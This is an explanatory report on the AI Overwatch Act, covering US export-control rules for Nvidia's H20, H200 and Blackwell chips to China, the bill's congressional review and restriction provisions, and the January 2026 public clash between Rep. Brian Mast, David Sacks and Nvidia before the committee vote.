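# Brian Mast versus David Sacks and Nvidia over the AI Overwatch Act

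## The people, the chips and the export rules before January 2026

The AI Overwatch Act is a bill that would let the United States Congress review and block sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and several other countries. Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, introduced it in December 2025, days after President Donald Trump agreed to let the chip designer Nvidia sell China a far more powerful processor than before. In January 2026, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, answered "Correct" to a social media post that called the bill an assault on the president's authority. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also opposed the bill publicly, and Mast accused him of fighting to arm Chinese military companies with American chips. Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on January 21 (Khawam, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, 2026). The two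 sides disagree about who should decide on chip exports and whether selling the chips serves the United States.

### The parties

Mast chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). That is why the bill about computer chips began there. Bill Huizenga, a cosponsor, chairs the subcommittee that handles export controls, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025).

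Before joining the White House, Sacks was a technology investor who had raised money for Trump in Silicon Valley. Fortune (2024) reported his appointment in December 2024 to the new post of "AI and crypto czar", Washington slang for an official who coordinates policy across agencies. His formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and he served as a special government employee, a status with a time limit. The White House waived ethics restrictions so that he could keep investments in the industries he advised on, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) complained in a letter questioning whether he had overstayed the limit. Reuters reported that Sacks, who held the post throughout the January clash, gave it up on March 26, 2026. He could advise the president and press members of Congress, but the Commerce Department had the power to grant or refuse export licenses.

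Nvidia designs most of the chips at issue and relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Its market value was $4.5 trillion in December 2025. In *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*, Boak (2025) attributed the company's success with the administration partly to Huang's close relationship with Trump. China was a limited part of Nvidia's business. In the quarter ending April 27, 2025, NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion in sales of its main China chip, roughly a tenth of its $44.1 billion in revenue, even though new export limits had cut the chip's sales short that quarter.

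### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for data centers. In training, thousands of these chips process huge amounts of data to build a model. In inference, they run the finished model to answer users. Training mostly needs calculating speed, while inference usually depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's stored values as it generates an answer.

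US export rules measure a chip's computing speed with a score called total processing performance (TPP). The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think tank analysis, gives the calculation, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,368. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion, for a TPP of 15,832. A top chip from the next generation, Blackwell, performs 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 60,000. The rounded scores and bandwidth figures below come from MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's research note.

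| | H20 | H200 | B300 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,400 | 15,800 | 60,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Status for China in late January 2026 | License required; some granted since summer 2025 | License required; case-by-case review since January 15 | License required; presumption of denial |

The Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, calculates that the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, but only a fifth more memory bandwidth. Nvidia had built the H20 for China by cutting processing power, which the export rules restricted most strictly, so the chip was still good at inference but weak at training. Access to the H200 therefore makes the most difference to Chinese laboratories that want to train large models.

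TPP also overstates Blackwell's speed advantage over the H200 for much current work. Shorter numbers are faster to process but less precise, and in late 2025 AI companies still did most of their training with numbers of 8 bits or more. At 8 bits, the Institute for Progress puts the Blackwell chip at 5,000 trillion operations a second, about two and a half times the H200's speed, but its TPP score is nearly four times as high. Blackwell's advantage in training will grow if developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 cannot process directly.

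### How an export license works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods and sets license requirements based on the reason for the control and the destination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). When a company applies to ship a listed chip to China, BIS and other reviewing agencies decide on the application under a review policy that BIS has written in advance.

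The review policy often determines whether an export license is granted. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the license unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Some trade lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export, although the law allows exceptions. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each application on its own record with no presumption either way, and can still refuse it. Moving a chip from the first policy to the second therefore makes a sale more likely. The executive branch can make that change and issue the licenses that follow without a vote in Congress.

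### From the H20 ban to the H200

Before 2018, the US let American firms sell China a wide range of chip products, which brought in revenue but also helped China develop some competitive capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Washington then tightened the controls, in part to thwart Chinese policies that put commercial advances in chips and AI to military use. The Biden administration based the controls on performance thresholds, and Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fall below them.

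Trump's second administration at first closed that opening. On April 9, 2025, the government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to send China the H20 or any chip that matched its bandwidth, according to a company securities filing (NVIDIA, 2025). Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later they added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". Press accounts and later commentary call the requirement a ban, and in practice it was one. NVIDIA could not ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments, and forecast about $8 billion in lost revenue for the next quarter.

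The ban lasted three months. Huang met Trump in July, and on July 14 Nvidia announced that it would sell the chip again, Fortune (2025) reported. NVIDIA wrote that the government had assured it that licenses "will be granted". Fortune (2025) described the reversal as part of a trade truce with China. The reversal produced few sales at first. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held in late August, executives told investors that some Chinese customers had licenses but that the company had shipped nothing under them. The administration also wanted 15 percent of the proceeds but had not yet written that demand into a regulation. Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the chip.

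The precedent mattered more to the later dispute than the sales did. American officials had long held that export controls imposed for national security were not negotiable. Khawam sees the H20 episode as a turn toward using them as a flexible tool of trade policy. The timing supports this reading, since the chip's capabilities were the same in July as in April, while the trade talks had progressed.

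Congress made its first serious attempt to intervene in September 2025, when Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, submitted the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. They wanted American buyers to have priority. Under the text in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company seeking a license to sell advanced chips to an arms-embargoed country would first have to publish the price and quantity of the intended sale. American buyers would then have at least 15 business days to claim the chips on the same terms. The seller would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, that it did not expect the sale to cause one or to reduce its production capacity, and that it was not giving foreign customers better prices. BIS would have to deny any application that lacked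 the certification.

The amendment covered less powerful Nvidia chips than its headline suggested, including the H20. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400, one of the amendment's thresholds, but the amendment also covered any chip with 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the H20 has almost three times that. A separate passage expressed the non-binding "sense of Congress" that the Commerce Department should deny all licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which would include the H200.

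The law firm Akin reported in *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) that Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure. In October the Senate still voted 77 to 20 to pass its defense bill with the amendment included, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version never contained the amendment, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025), so the negotiators who merged the two bills had to decide whether to keep it.

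The technology industry split over the amendment. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy Nvidia's chips in bulk, wanted first claim on them. Nvidia replied that it would never deprive American customers and that the amendment would restrict global competition. Huang went to Washington on December 3, and within days negotiators left the amendment out of the final bill. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, published in Transport Topics, called this a massive lobbying win for the company. The White House had also lobbied against the amendment, so it is unclear how far Nvidia could have got alone.

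On December 8, 2025, with the amendment no longer an obstacle, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. He promised gains for American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and said China's leader, Xi Jinping, had "responded positively". The permission did not cover Blackwell chips or Rubin, the generation due after them. A month earlier, Trump had declined to allow the sale of even a reduced Blackwell chip to China. He promised the same approach for Nvidia's American rivals, including Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). Nvidia praised the decision as "a thoughtful balance", Boak reported.

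In the announcement, Trump wrote that "25% will be paid to the United States of America," according to DW, but he did not specify 25 percent of what. Collecting the money was legally awkward because ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee "in connection with" an export license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration decided to tax the chips as imports instead. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and Nvidia would have to bring them to the United States for inspection before sending them on to China. On January 14, 2026, Trump used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president "adjust" imports that threaten national security, to put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips. He exempted chips for American data centers, research, startups and most other domestic uses.

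Whether this is lawful remains open. The Congressional Research Service observes that the exemptions may leave the tariff applying only to China-bound chips, which would make it look like a license fee. Defenders can answer that the tariff might still apply to some chips for domestic use, and that it would not apply to a chip made in the United States and sold to China. No court appears to have interpreted ECRA's ban on fees.

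### The January 2026 rule

The other half of the arrangement was a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau announced the rule and filed the text on January 13, 2026, which is why some accounts give that date. The rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and took effect on January 15. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that sales of the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

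The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moves a chip from presumption of denial to case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are under both limits, but the B300 exceeds them. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule was published. The easier policy covers only shipments from the United States to users in China and Macau. Shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to a Chinese company's data centers abroad. A seller who wants the easier review must therefore first bring the chips into the United States, where the tariff is due.

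Several of the conditions protect American supply, an aim BIS borrowed from the GAIN AI Act without adopting the act's right of first refusal. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality meant for American users. For each chip model, the computing power a seller ships to China may not exceed 50 percent of what it has shipped to American customers. The count starts with the model's first commercial sale in the United States, so H200s that American companies have already bought raise the limit for China. Khawam cites an estimate that the cap would still allow sales to China of nearly 900,000 chips of the H200's class.

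The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must also describe the physical security at the site receiving them. Because a data center can rent out its chips over the internet, the exporter must list any intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and explain how the buyer screens its customers. A buyer that rents out computing may not pass on models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment in the United States, but it may test only a sample of the chips.

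One of these two sets of promises is easier to check than the other. A laboratory in the United States can measure a chip's speed, and BIS can compare Nvidia's American and Chinese sales. It is harder to see what happens inside a Chinese data center, so the exporter depends largely on the buyer for that information. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", which lets the agency decide how much to check.

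BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more license applications a year. It did not seek public comment beforehand because ECRA exempts such rules from notice-and-comment requirements. The same exemption would let this administration or a later one reverse the policy just as quickly.

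## What the AI Overwatch Act would do

Mast's bill, H.R. 6875, would write limits on chip sales into the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), so that only another act of Congress could remove them. Before licensing the sale of an advanced AI chip to China, the Commerce Department would have to justify the license to two congressional committees and then wait while Congress decided whether to block it. The bill would also let approved American cloud companies ship chips to most other countries without licenses they now need.

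Mast introduced the bill on December 18, 2025, and rewrote it before the committee vote on January 21, 2026. The committee adopted the new text without objection. Mast said the new text drew in part on "technical assistance" from the Trump administration, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The two versions differ most in how they treat the strongest and newest chips.

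| | As introduced, December 18, 2025 | As amended in committee, January 21, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | Congress reviews each license | Congress reviews each license |
| Top Blackwell chips | Congress reviews each license | Commerce must deny every license |
| Chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 | Same treatment as older chips | Commerce must deny the license if the chip meets the bill's tests for computing power |
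| Review period | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 during the summer recess |
| Countries of concern | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia; the secretary of state may add other arms-embargoed countries |
| Earliest change to the thresholds | 18 months after a required strategy reaches Congress | 24 months after the strategy reaches Congress |

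Khawam describes the January version in detail. In June 2026, Mast proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that closely matches it (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment gives exact figures for the chips that Commerce could never license.

### Which chips need review

The bill's term for a chip that needs review is a "covered integrated circuit". Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), the bill as introduced, this includes any data center chip or computer that Commerce already lists in its main export-control categories for advanced computing, along with close equivalents. It also includes any data center chip that meets at least one of six tests:

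- a TPP (the score for computing speed) of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400, if performance density is at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600, if performance density is at least 3.2
- at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth
- at least 1,100 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth
- at least 1,700 gigabytes per second of memory and interconnect bandwidth combined

Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimeters. Without a density test, a company could sell many small chips that each stayed under the TPP limit but together matched the performance of a large one. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters in training because developers spread the work over thousands of chips.

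The H20 stays under every limit on computing power, but its memory bandwidth brings it under review, as it would have under the GAIN AI Act. Its TPP is too low for the first two tests. The third requires a density of 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9, based on a silicon area of about 814 square millimeters.

| | H20 | H200 | B300 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP (limit 4,800) | 2,368, under | 15,832, over | 60,000, over |
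| Memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second (limit 1,400) | 4,000, over | 4,800, over | 8,000, over |
| Status under the December version | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Status under the January version | Covered | Covered | Restricted: no license possible |

Khawam is more cautious about the H20, writing that the bandwidth tests "may still capture" it. The December wording almost certainly covers the chip, and Mast's June amendment contains the same six tests. The bill would therefore put Congress in charge of reviewing the H20, the weaker chip that Trump had cleared for China the previous summer, before the H200 decision.

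The December text fixes the formulas for TPP and performance density as they stood on December 15, 2025, so Commerce could not exempt a chip by changing how it calculates the scores. The text excludes chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as those in game consoles.

The license requirement depends on who owns the buyer as well as where the buyer is. It applies to any company that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A Chinese company's data center in Malaysia would count as a Chinese buyer. But if that company rented computing time from a Malaysian owner, the bill would not require a license for the rental, because no chips would be transferred. The bill deals with such remote access only by requiring the administration to address it in a strategy for Congress.

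### How the review works

Commerce would have to send Congress a copy of a license application at least 30 days before approving it. The submission would include the number and type of chips, the final user and every condition on the sale. Under the December text, it would also include three certifications and the analysis behind them. Commerce could not avoid the review by issuing a general license, which lets exporters ship without applying each time.

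Commerce would have to certify, among other things, that the sale comes with "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer does not support, even indirectly, the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern. This covers the buyer's past, present and future conduct. Because Chinese law obliges companies to help the country's security services, Commerce would also have to explain how the license conditions deal with that obligation. Mast's June amendment is stricter and would require Commerce to certify that the US government has "no information indicating" such support.

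To protect American buyers, the December text also requires Commerce to certify that the sale will not reduce the supply of covered chips for Americans, and that there are enough major components, such as high-bandwidth memory, to meet all American demand. *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement from the advocacy group FDD Action, defends this requirement by arguing that American firms should not have to wait behind customers in countries of concern. Under the January rule, the exporter makes a similar promise to Commerce, while the bill would require Commerce to certify it to Congress. The June amendment drops the phrase about meeting all demand, which would have been very hard to certify during a shortage.

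Finally, Commerce must certify that the sale "will not adversely impact" the American lead over the buyer's country in total installed processing power. A literal reading could rule out almost any sale. If the United States had computing power equal to 10 million H200s and China had the equivalent of 1 million, selling China 10,000 more would reduce the ratio from 10 to 9.9. Commerce could answer that such a small change is not "adverse", or that American companies are adding chips faster than China is. The December text does not define "adversely impact", so the provision's effect would depend largely on how the administration read it.

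Commerce must also include a technical assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI, including market share in chips, models and cloud services. The director of national intelligence could add a different assessment, which would give Congress a view from outside the department that proposed the sale.

The package goes to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls in the Senate. Commerce cannot issue the license until 30 days after the committees receive the package. If Congress enacts a joint resolution within those 30 days prohibiting the sale, Commerce cannot issue the license.

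Sales of such chips could go ahead if Congress did nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* therefore overstates the requirement when it says that sales would need approval from Congress.

The December text makes it easier for members to force a vote on a joint resolution. In the Senate, it applies the fast-track procedure used for arms sales. Senators can bring a resolution to the floor even if a committee does not act, and limits on debate prevent a filibuster. In the House, a resolution gets priority only after a committee reports it, so a reluctant committee could hold it back. Mast's June amendment omits both provisions, so a vote within 30 days would be harder to get. The Senate companion, the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, has the 30-day wait but no clause on joint resolutions.

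Read literally, the June amendment's longer summer wait delays a license without giving Congress more time to block it. Commerce must wait 60 days instead of 30 if it sends a package between July 10 and September 7, but Congress still has only 30 days to enact a resolution under the bill.

### An example: H200s for a Chinese cloud company

Suppose the bill has become law, licensing has resumed, and Nvidia applies to sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in China. Commerce first reviews the application under its January rule and can refuse the sale without involving Congress. To approve it, Commerce must prepare the certifications.

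The buyer would then matter a great deal. The Pentagon lists Tencent, one of China's largest cloud companies, as a Chinese military company. Commerce would have to explain how such a firm could use 10,000 chips without supporting the military, even indirectly. A smaller company with no known military ties would be easier to certify, though Chinese law could still oblige it to help the security services.

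If Commerce signs the certifications and both committees receive the package on March 1, Commerce can issue the license on March 31 unless Congress acts. Nvidia would still have to meet the conditions of the January rule, including testing in the United States, before shipping the chips.

To block the license, the House and Senate must pass the same joint resolution. If the president signs it, the sale is blocked, but a veto is more likely because the president's Commerce Department proposed the sale. The Constitution gives the president ten days to decide, not counting Sundays, so Congress would have to pass the resolution by about March 17 to be sure of having time to override a veto by March 31. An override takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Khawam notes that Congress has never blocked an arms sale through the equivalent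 process.

Congress could still enact a resolution in April, since it can pass a law against a sale at any time. But by then Commerce might have issued the license and Nvidia might have shipped some of the chips.

The certifications could be a bigger obstacle to a single sale of H200s than the vote, because an official who took them literally might never sign. But the December text doesn't let the committees reject a weak certification or stop the 30-day clock while they ask for a better one. An administration determined to sell could sign with little evidence, and Congress's only remedy under the bill would be a joint resolution.

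Darrell Issa, a California Republican who voted "present" on the bill, wanted to ensure that the congressional review would not delay chip production, Roll Call reported. He suggested moving the review to the beginning of the application process. That could spare manufacturers a late surprise, but Congress would then review a sale before the Commerce Department had settled its conditions.

### The chips that Commerce could not license

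In January the committee added a category of "restricted" chips. Commerce would have to deny every license to sell them to a country of concern, and no certification or vote under the review process could change that. Khawam points out that the bill lacks even the emergency waiver that the president has under the Arms Export Control Act (AECA), which Mast used as a model.

Mast's June amendment would restrict a chip if its total processing performance (TPP) is 21,000 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 21 or more. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a density of about 19. The B300's TPP is almost three times the 21,000 limit.

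Commerce's January rule also uses 21,000 as the TPP ceiling for case-by-case review. Commerce already presumes that it will deny licenses for Blackwell chips, so the immediate change for those chips would be smaller than the word "ban" suggests. But Commerce can now make exceptions to that presumption or rewrite its own rule, and under the bill it could do neither. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), describes the bill as writing important security requirements from the H200 rule into law.

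The restricted category also includes many new chips weaker than the H200. Commerce would have to deny a license for any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that meets any of the three covered-chip tests involving TPP. Khawam says this is meant to prevent another H20. Under the bill, Nvidia could not get around the 21,000 TPP threshold by designing a new chip with a TPP of 20,000 to sell to China.

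Because of the date, Commerce could license an H200 with a TPP of 15,832 but would have to refuse a new chip with a TPP of 5,000, less than a third as powerful. The rule for new chips also leaves out the bandwidth tests, so a new chip with the H20's computing power, density and memory would go to Congress for review, like the H20. Nvidia could still develop chips for China that were good at running models, provided they were weak at training them.

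It is also not always obvious when a company first marketed a chip, because the June amendment does not define "first marketed for sale". In July 2026 the government was still reviewing the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip, according to Forkast. Nvidia might argue that it had offered the design to customers before 2026, but that would help only if the chip was also below the higher limits.

The restriction would become tighter in practice over time, because American companies would move on to newer chips while Commerce could still license nothing more powerful than H200-generation chips for China.

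### Existing licenses, the freeze and the strategy

Both versions would cancel every license Commerce had already issued for covered chips to buyers in countries of concern. According to Forkast, Reuters reported in July 2026 that Commerce had cleared two Chinese companies, ZTE Kangxun Telecom and Maginfra, to buy H200s. Those licenses would end the day the bill became law, and any chips Nvidia had not yet shipped would need new licenses. The December text contains no grace period and no provision for recovering chips already in China.

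Commerce would then have to deny all new licenses until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy on chips and AI. If the strategy arrived on March 1, the freeze would end on March 15. A 30-day review that began that day would end on April 14, so no one could lawfully ship an H200 to China before then.

Neither the December text nor the June amendment sets a deadline for the strategy, so an administration that opposed chip sales could keep the freeze in place by never submitting it. An administration that wanted sales would have a strong reason to finish it quickly.

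The December version calls for a "national security strategy" on access to American chips. The January version calls for a broader "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for keeping the US lead over China. Both the December version and the June amendment require the administration to determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones. Sacks's case for selling depends heavily on the answer. The December version assigns that question to the director of national intelligence, while the June amendment assigns the whole strategy to the Commerce Department and other agencies in coordination with the director.

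Under the January version, Commerce could not change the thresholds for covered or restricted chips until 24 months after the strategy reached Congress. After that, it could change them only if the change would not harm national security, the agencies that review export policy approved it, and Commerce had consulted the two committees and updated the strategy at least 30 days before. The December version set the wait at 18 months and required only a majority vote of the agencies.

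Khawam calculates that the lock would last for most of Trump's second term. But if the strategy reached Congress after January 20, 2027, the lock would still be in force when Trump leaves office on January 20, 2029, and his administration could never change the thresholds.

### The "two-year ban"

Some reports of the committee vote described a different kind of limit. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that the bill now included "a two-year ban" on selling Blackwell chips to China as part of a bipartisan agreement. *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), from Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office, also linked Democratic support to an amendment banning sales for two years.

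The act would require Commerce to deny licenses for restricted chips and would lock the thresholds that define those chips for 24 months. In the June wording, the ban has no end date. After 24 months Commerce may raise the thresholds so that some Blackwell chips no longer count as restricted, but if it does nothing, the ban continues. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the new category would stop Blackwell sales for "at least two years", which is more accurate than calling it a two-year ban.

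The ban would probably last longer than 24 months even if Commerce wanted to end it, because the 24 months begin when the administration's strategy reaches Congress. If the strategy took six months to write, Commerce could not relax the limits until two and a half years after the bill became law. A Senate version prepared for the defense bill in July 2026 would shorten the ban to 18 months, according to a news report posted by the Office of Sen. Banks (2026).

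Mast's bill would delay H200 sales and let Congress review them, but it would not ban them. Meeks, a Democrat, accepted it, although he had introduced a separate bill to prohibit the sales and said he wished Mast's bill did the same.

### American cloud companies abroad

The bill sets looser rules for a "trusted United States person". Khawam says Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle are among the companies that could qualify. Under the December text, such a company could send covered chips to any country not on the list of concern without the main licenses that Commerce now requires, as long as the company or its subsidiary still owned and controlled the chips once they were running. If Microsoft qualified, it could use the exemption to equip its own data center in an allied country, but not to sell the chips to a local company.

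To qualify, a company must protect its chips against theft, diversion and unauthorized remote access, and undergo yearly audits or attest that it meets the main requirements. It may not put more than half of its covered computing power outside the United States. The December text also bars companies in which any one entity based in a country of concern owns more than 10 percent. Under that text, several Chinese investors could have held 10 percent each. Mast's June amendment prevents this by applying the limit to their combined share. The amendment also requires companies to know who their customers are, which is useful because the bill does not require a license for renting out computing power.

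The exemption appears to include Blackwell chips, because the June amendment defines a restricted chip as a type of covered chip. An American cloud company could therefore install Blackwell chips in an allied country, even though nobody could sell them to China. However, the June amendment excludes more destinations than the December text. It rules out every country under an arms embargo, as well as Hong Kong and Macau.

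Commerce would have 90 days after the bill became law to seek public comment and write the rules for choosing trusted companies. It would also have to "consider options" for extending the exemption to allies, but would not have to adopt any.

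## The week of the clash: the online campaign, the replies and the committee vote

For four weeks after Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act, few people outside Congress paid it much attention. That changed between January 14 and January 21, 2026. Mast's committee held a hearing on AI and China, a dozen conservative accounts attacked the bill on X, Sacks sided with them, and the committee approved the bill anyway.

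### January 14: the hearing

The hearing took place a day after the Commerce Department filed its rule on H200 sales, and the same day Trump imposed the chip tariff. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), Mast argued that the AI race would directly affect the military balance between the United States and China. He called the race unusual because AI helps improve AI, so a country that gets ahead tends to get further ahead.

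The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) lists three witnesses, including Matt Pottinger and Jon Finer. Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In testimony published by FDD (2026), a hawkish think tank, he offered to dispel "myths" that he said were leading policymakers toward a losing path against China. Finer, who was principal deputy national security adviser under President Joe Biden from 2021 to 2025, said in *Written Statement of Jon Finer* (2026) that he was speaking only for himself.

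The third witness, Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, told the committee that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security. He then admitted that he had copied this message word for word from the Trump administration. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, also criticized the sales. Axios reported him as saying that China steals a great deal of American intellectual property, "but we don't have to sell it to them".

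### January 15 and 16: the posts and "Correct"

At 10:49 on Thursday morning, Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's 2020 campaign until July 2020, wrote on X that Democrats were lying to House Republicans about the bill, which he called "a Trojan horse". The economist Peter St Onge attacked the bill six minutes later. By Friday afternoon, 12 accounts had published at least 13 posts against it. The accounts had about 9.2 million followers in total, though many people probably followed more than one of them. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, had the most followers, 1.8 million. She called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and urged lawmakers to kill it.

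At 6:20 on Thursday evening, an account called Wall Street Mav published the post that drew in the White House. The author acknowledged that Mast had sponsored the bill but claimed that "Never Trumpers" (Republicans who have always opposed Trump) were orchestrating it with former Obama and Biden staff. The author also claimed that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had hired former Biden staff to push the issue, Reuters reported.

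Sacks reposted this that night with the comment "Correct". He may have meant only the post's argument about presidential authority, but he did not say so, and neither his spokesperson nor the White House answered Reuters's questions. The post's wording on that point, that the bill would "restrict the President's ability to restrict AI chip export controls", was also muddled. Read literally, it is fairly accurate, because the bill would make it harder for a president to relax the controls.

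### January 16 to 20: the replies

Mast answered Sacks on X by praising Trump. He wrote that the president had been "beyond wise" to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking tools and to ban sales of Blackwell chips, and said he would build on those decisions. Mast wrote that Sacks could advise Trump to sell the H200, but "I advise the opposite". This let him oppose the H200 sales without attacking Trump, who had approved them.

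The Hill reported that Mast told Loomer her case "isn't a serious argument" and that she was repeating Nvidia's lobbying points. He told Axios that his job was "not to be a yes-man" to Sacks or Huang.

On Saturday, January 17, Mast attacked Nvidia. Huang, then its chief executive, had no account on X, so Mast tagged the company and wrote that Huang and his "paid minions" were fighting to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. He challenged Huang to a debate "anytime, anywhere" (Haider, 2026, *Military Veteran Rep. Mast Accuses Nvidia, Jensen Huang*). Mast also called Nvidia "woke" and the biggest financial supporter of Ilhan Omar, a Democratic congresswoman. Federal law forbids corporations to donate to candidates for Congress, so he could at most have been referring to donations from employees or a company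 political committee.

An unnamed "close White House ally" was just as personal about Mast, telling Axios that he seemed to want to be "Huawei's Employee of the Month". Huawei is a Chinese competitor of Nvidia. Mast replied that Huawei's chips were inferior and that he was the one standing up to China. John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesperson, told Axios that the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting" foreign competitors. In the remarks Axios quoted, Rizzo did not address the accusation that Nvidia was paying people to post.

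On January 20, the day before the vote, Amodei told the World Economic Forum in Davos that shipping the chips would be "a big mistake" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on the bill or on the claim that the company was behind it.

### January 21: the vote

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backs the bill, also lobbied before the vote. It sent Republicans on the committee a fact sheet answering the arguments against the bill. According to Axios, the group argued that China had admitted it could not beat the United States in AI without better chips, and that the bill would support Trump's own AI plan by speeding up exports to allies.

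Several Republicans used the meeting to attack the online campaign. Warren Davidson of Ohio blamed "influencers at the behest of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists" for spreading lies and half-truths. Bill Huizenga of Michigan said people were "literally being paid" to hold these opinions. Neither Axios nor Roll Call reported that either man gave evidence for his claim. Mast told members that Huang could sell as many chips as he liked if they were only for playing war games on an Xbox, but that they were about "the future of military warfare".

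The parties split most sharply over an amendment from Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, to add a statement that selling H200s to China endangers national security. The statement would have had no legal force, but supporting it would have meant publicly condemning Trump's decision to allow the sales. Republicans were willing to vote for a power to review the president's chip sales, but they voted the amendment down along party lines. Mast objected that it would "disregard" the security conditions his bill placed on sales.

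The committee then approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Every Democrat who voted was in favor. Republicans Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia voted no, and neither explained his vote at the meeting. Darrell Issa of California, the Republican who voted present, said the bill began to make Congress a regulator, and "Congress is not a good regulator". He hoped members would revise it together with the administration.

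One source told Reuters that the bill's chances of passing had risen after the media campaign against it. That is possible, since the posts brought a little-known bill to national attention and annoyed Republicans on the committee. But the claim comes from one unnamed person, and a committee usually approves a bill its chairman wrote. Getting the bill through the full House was harder. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had a large say in whether it got a vote there, and he had not taken a position.

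### What the Model Republic investigation found

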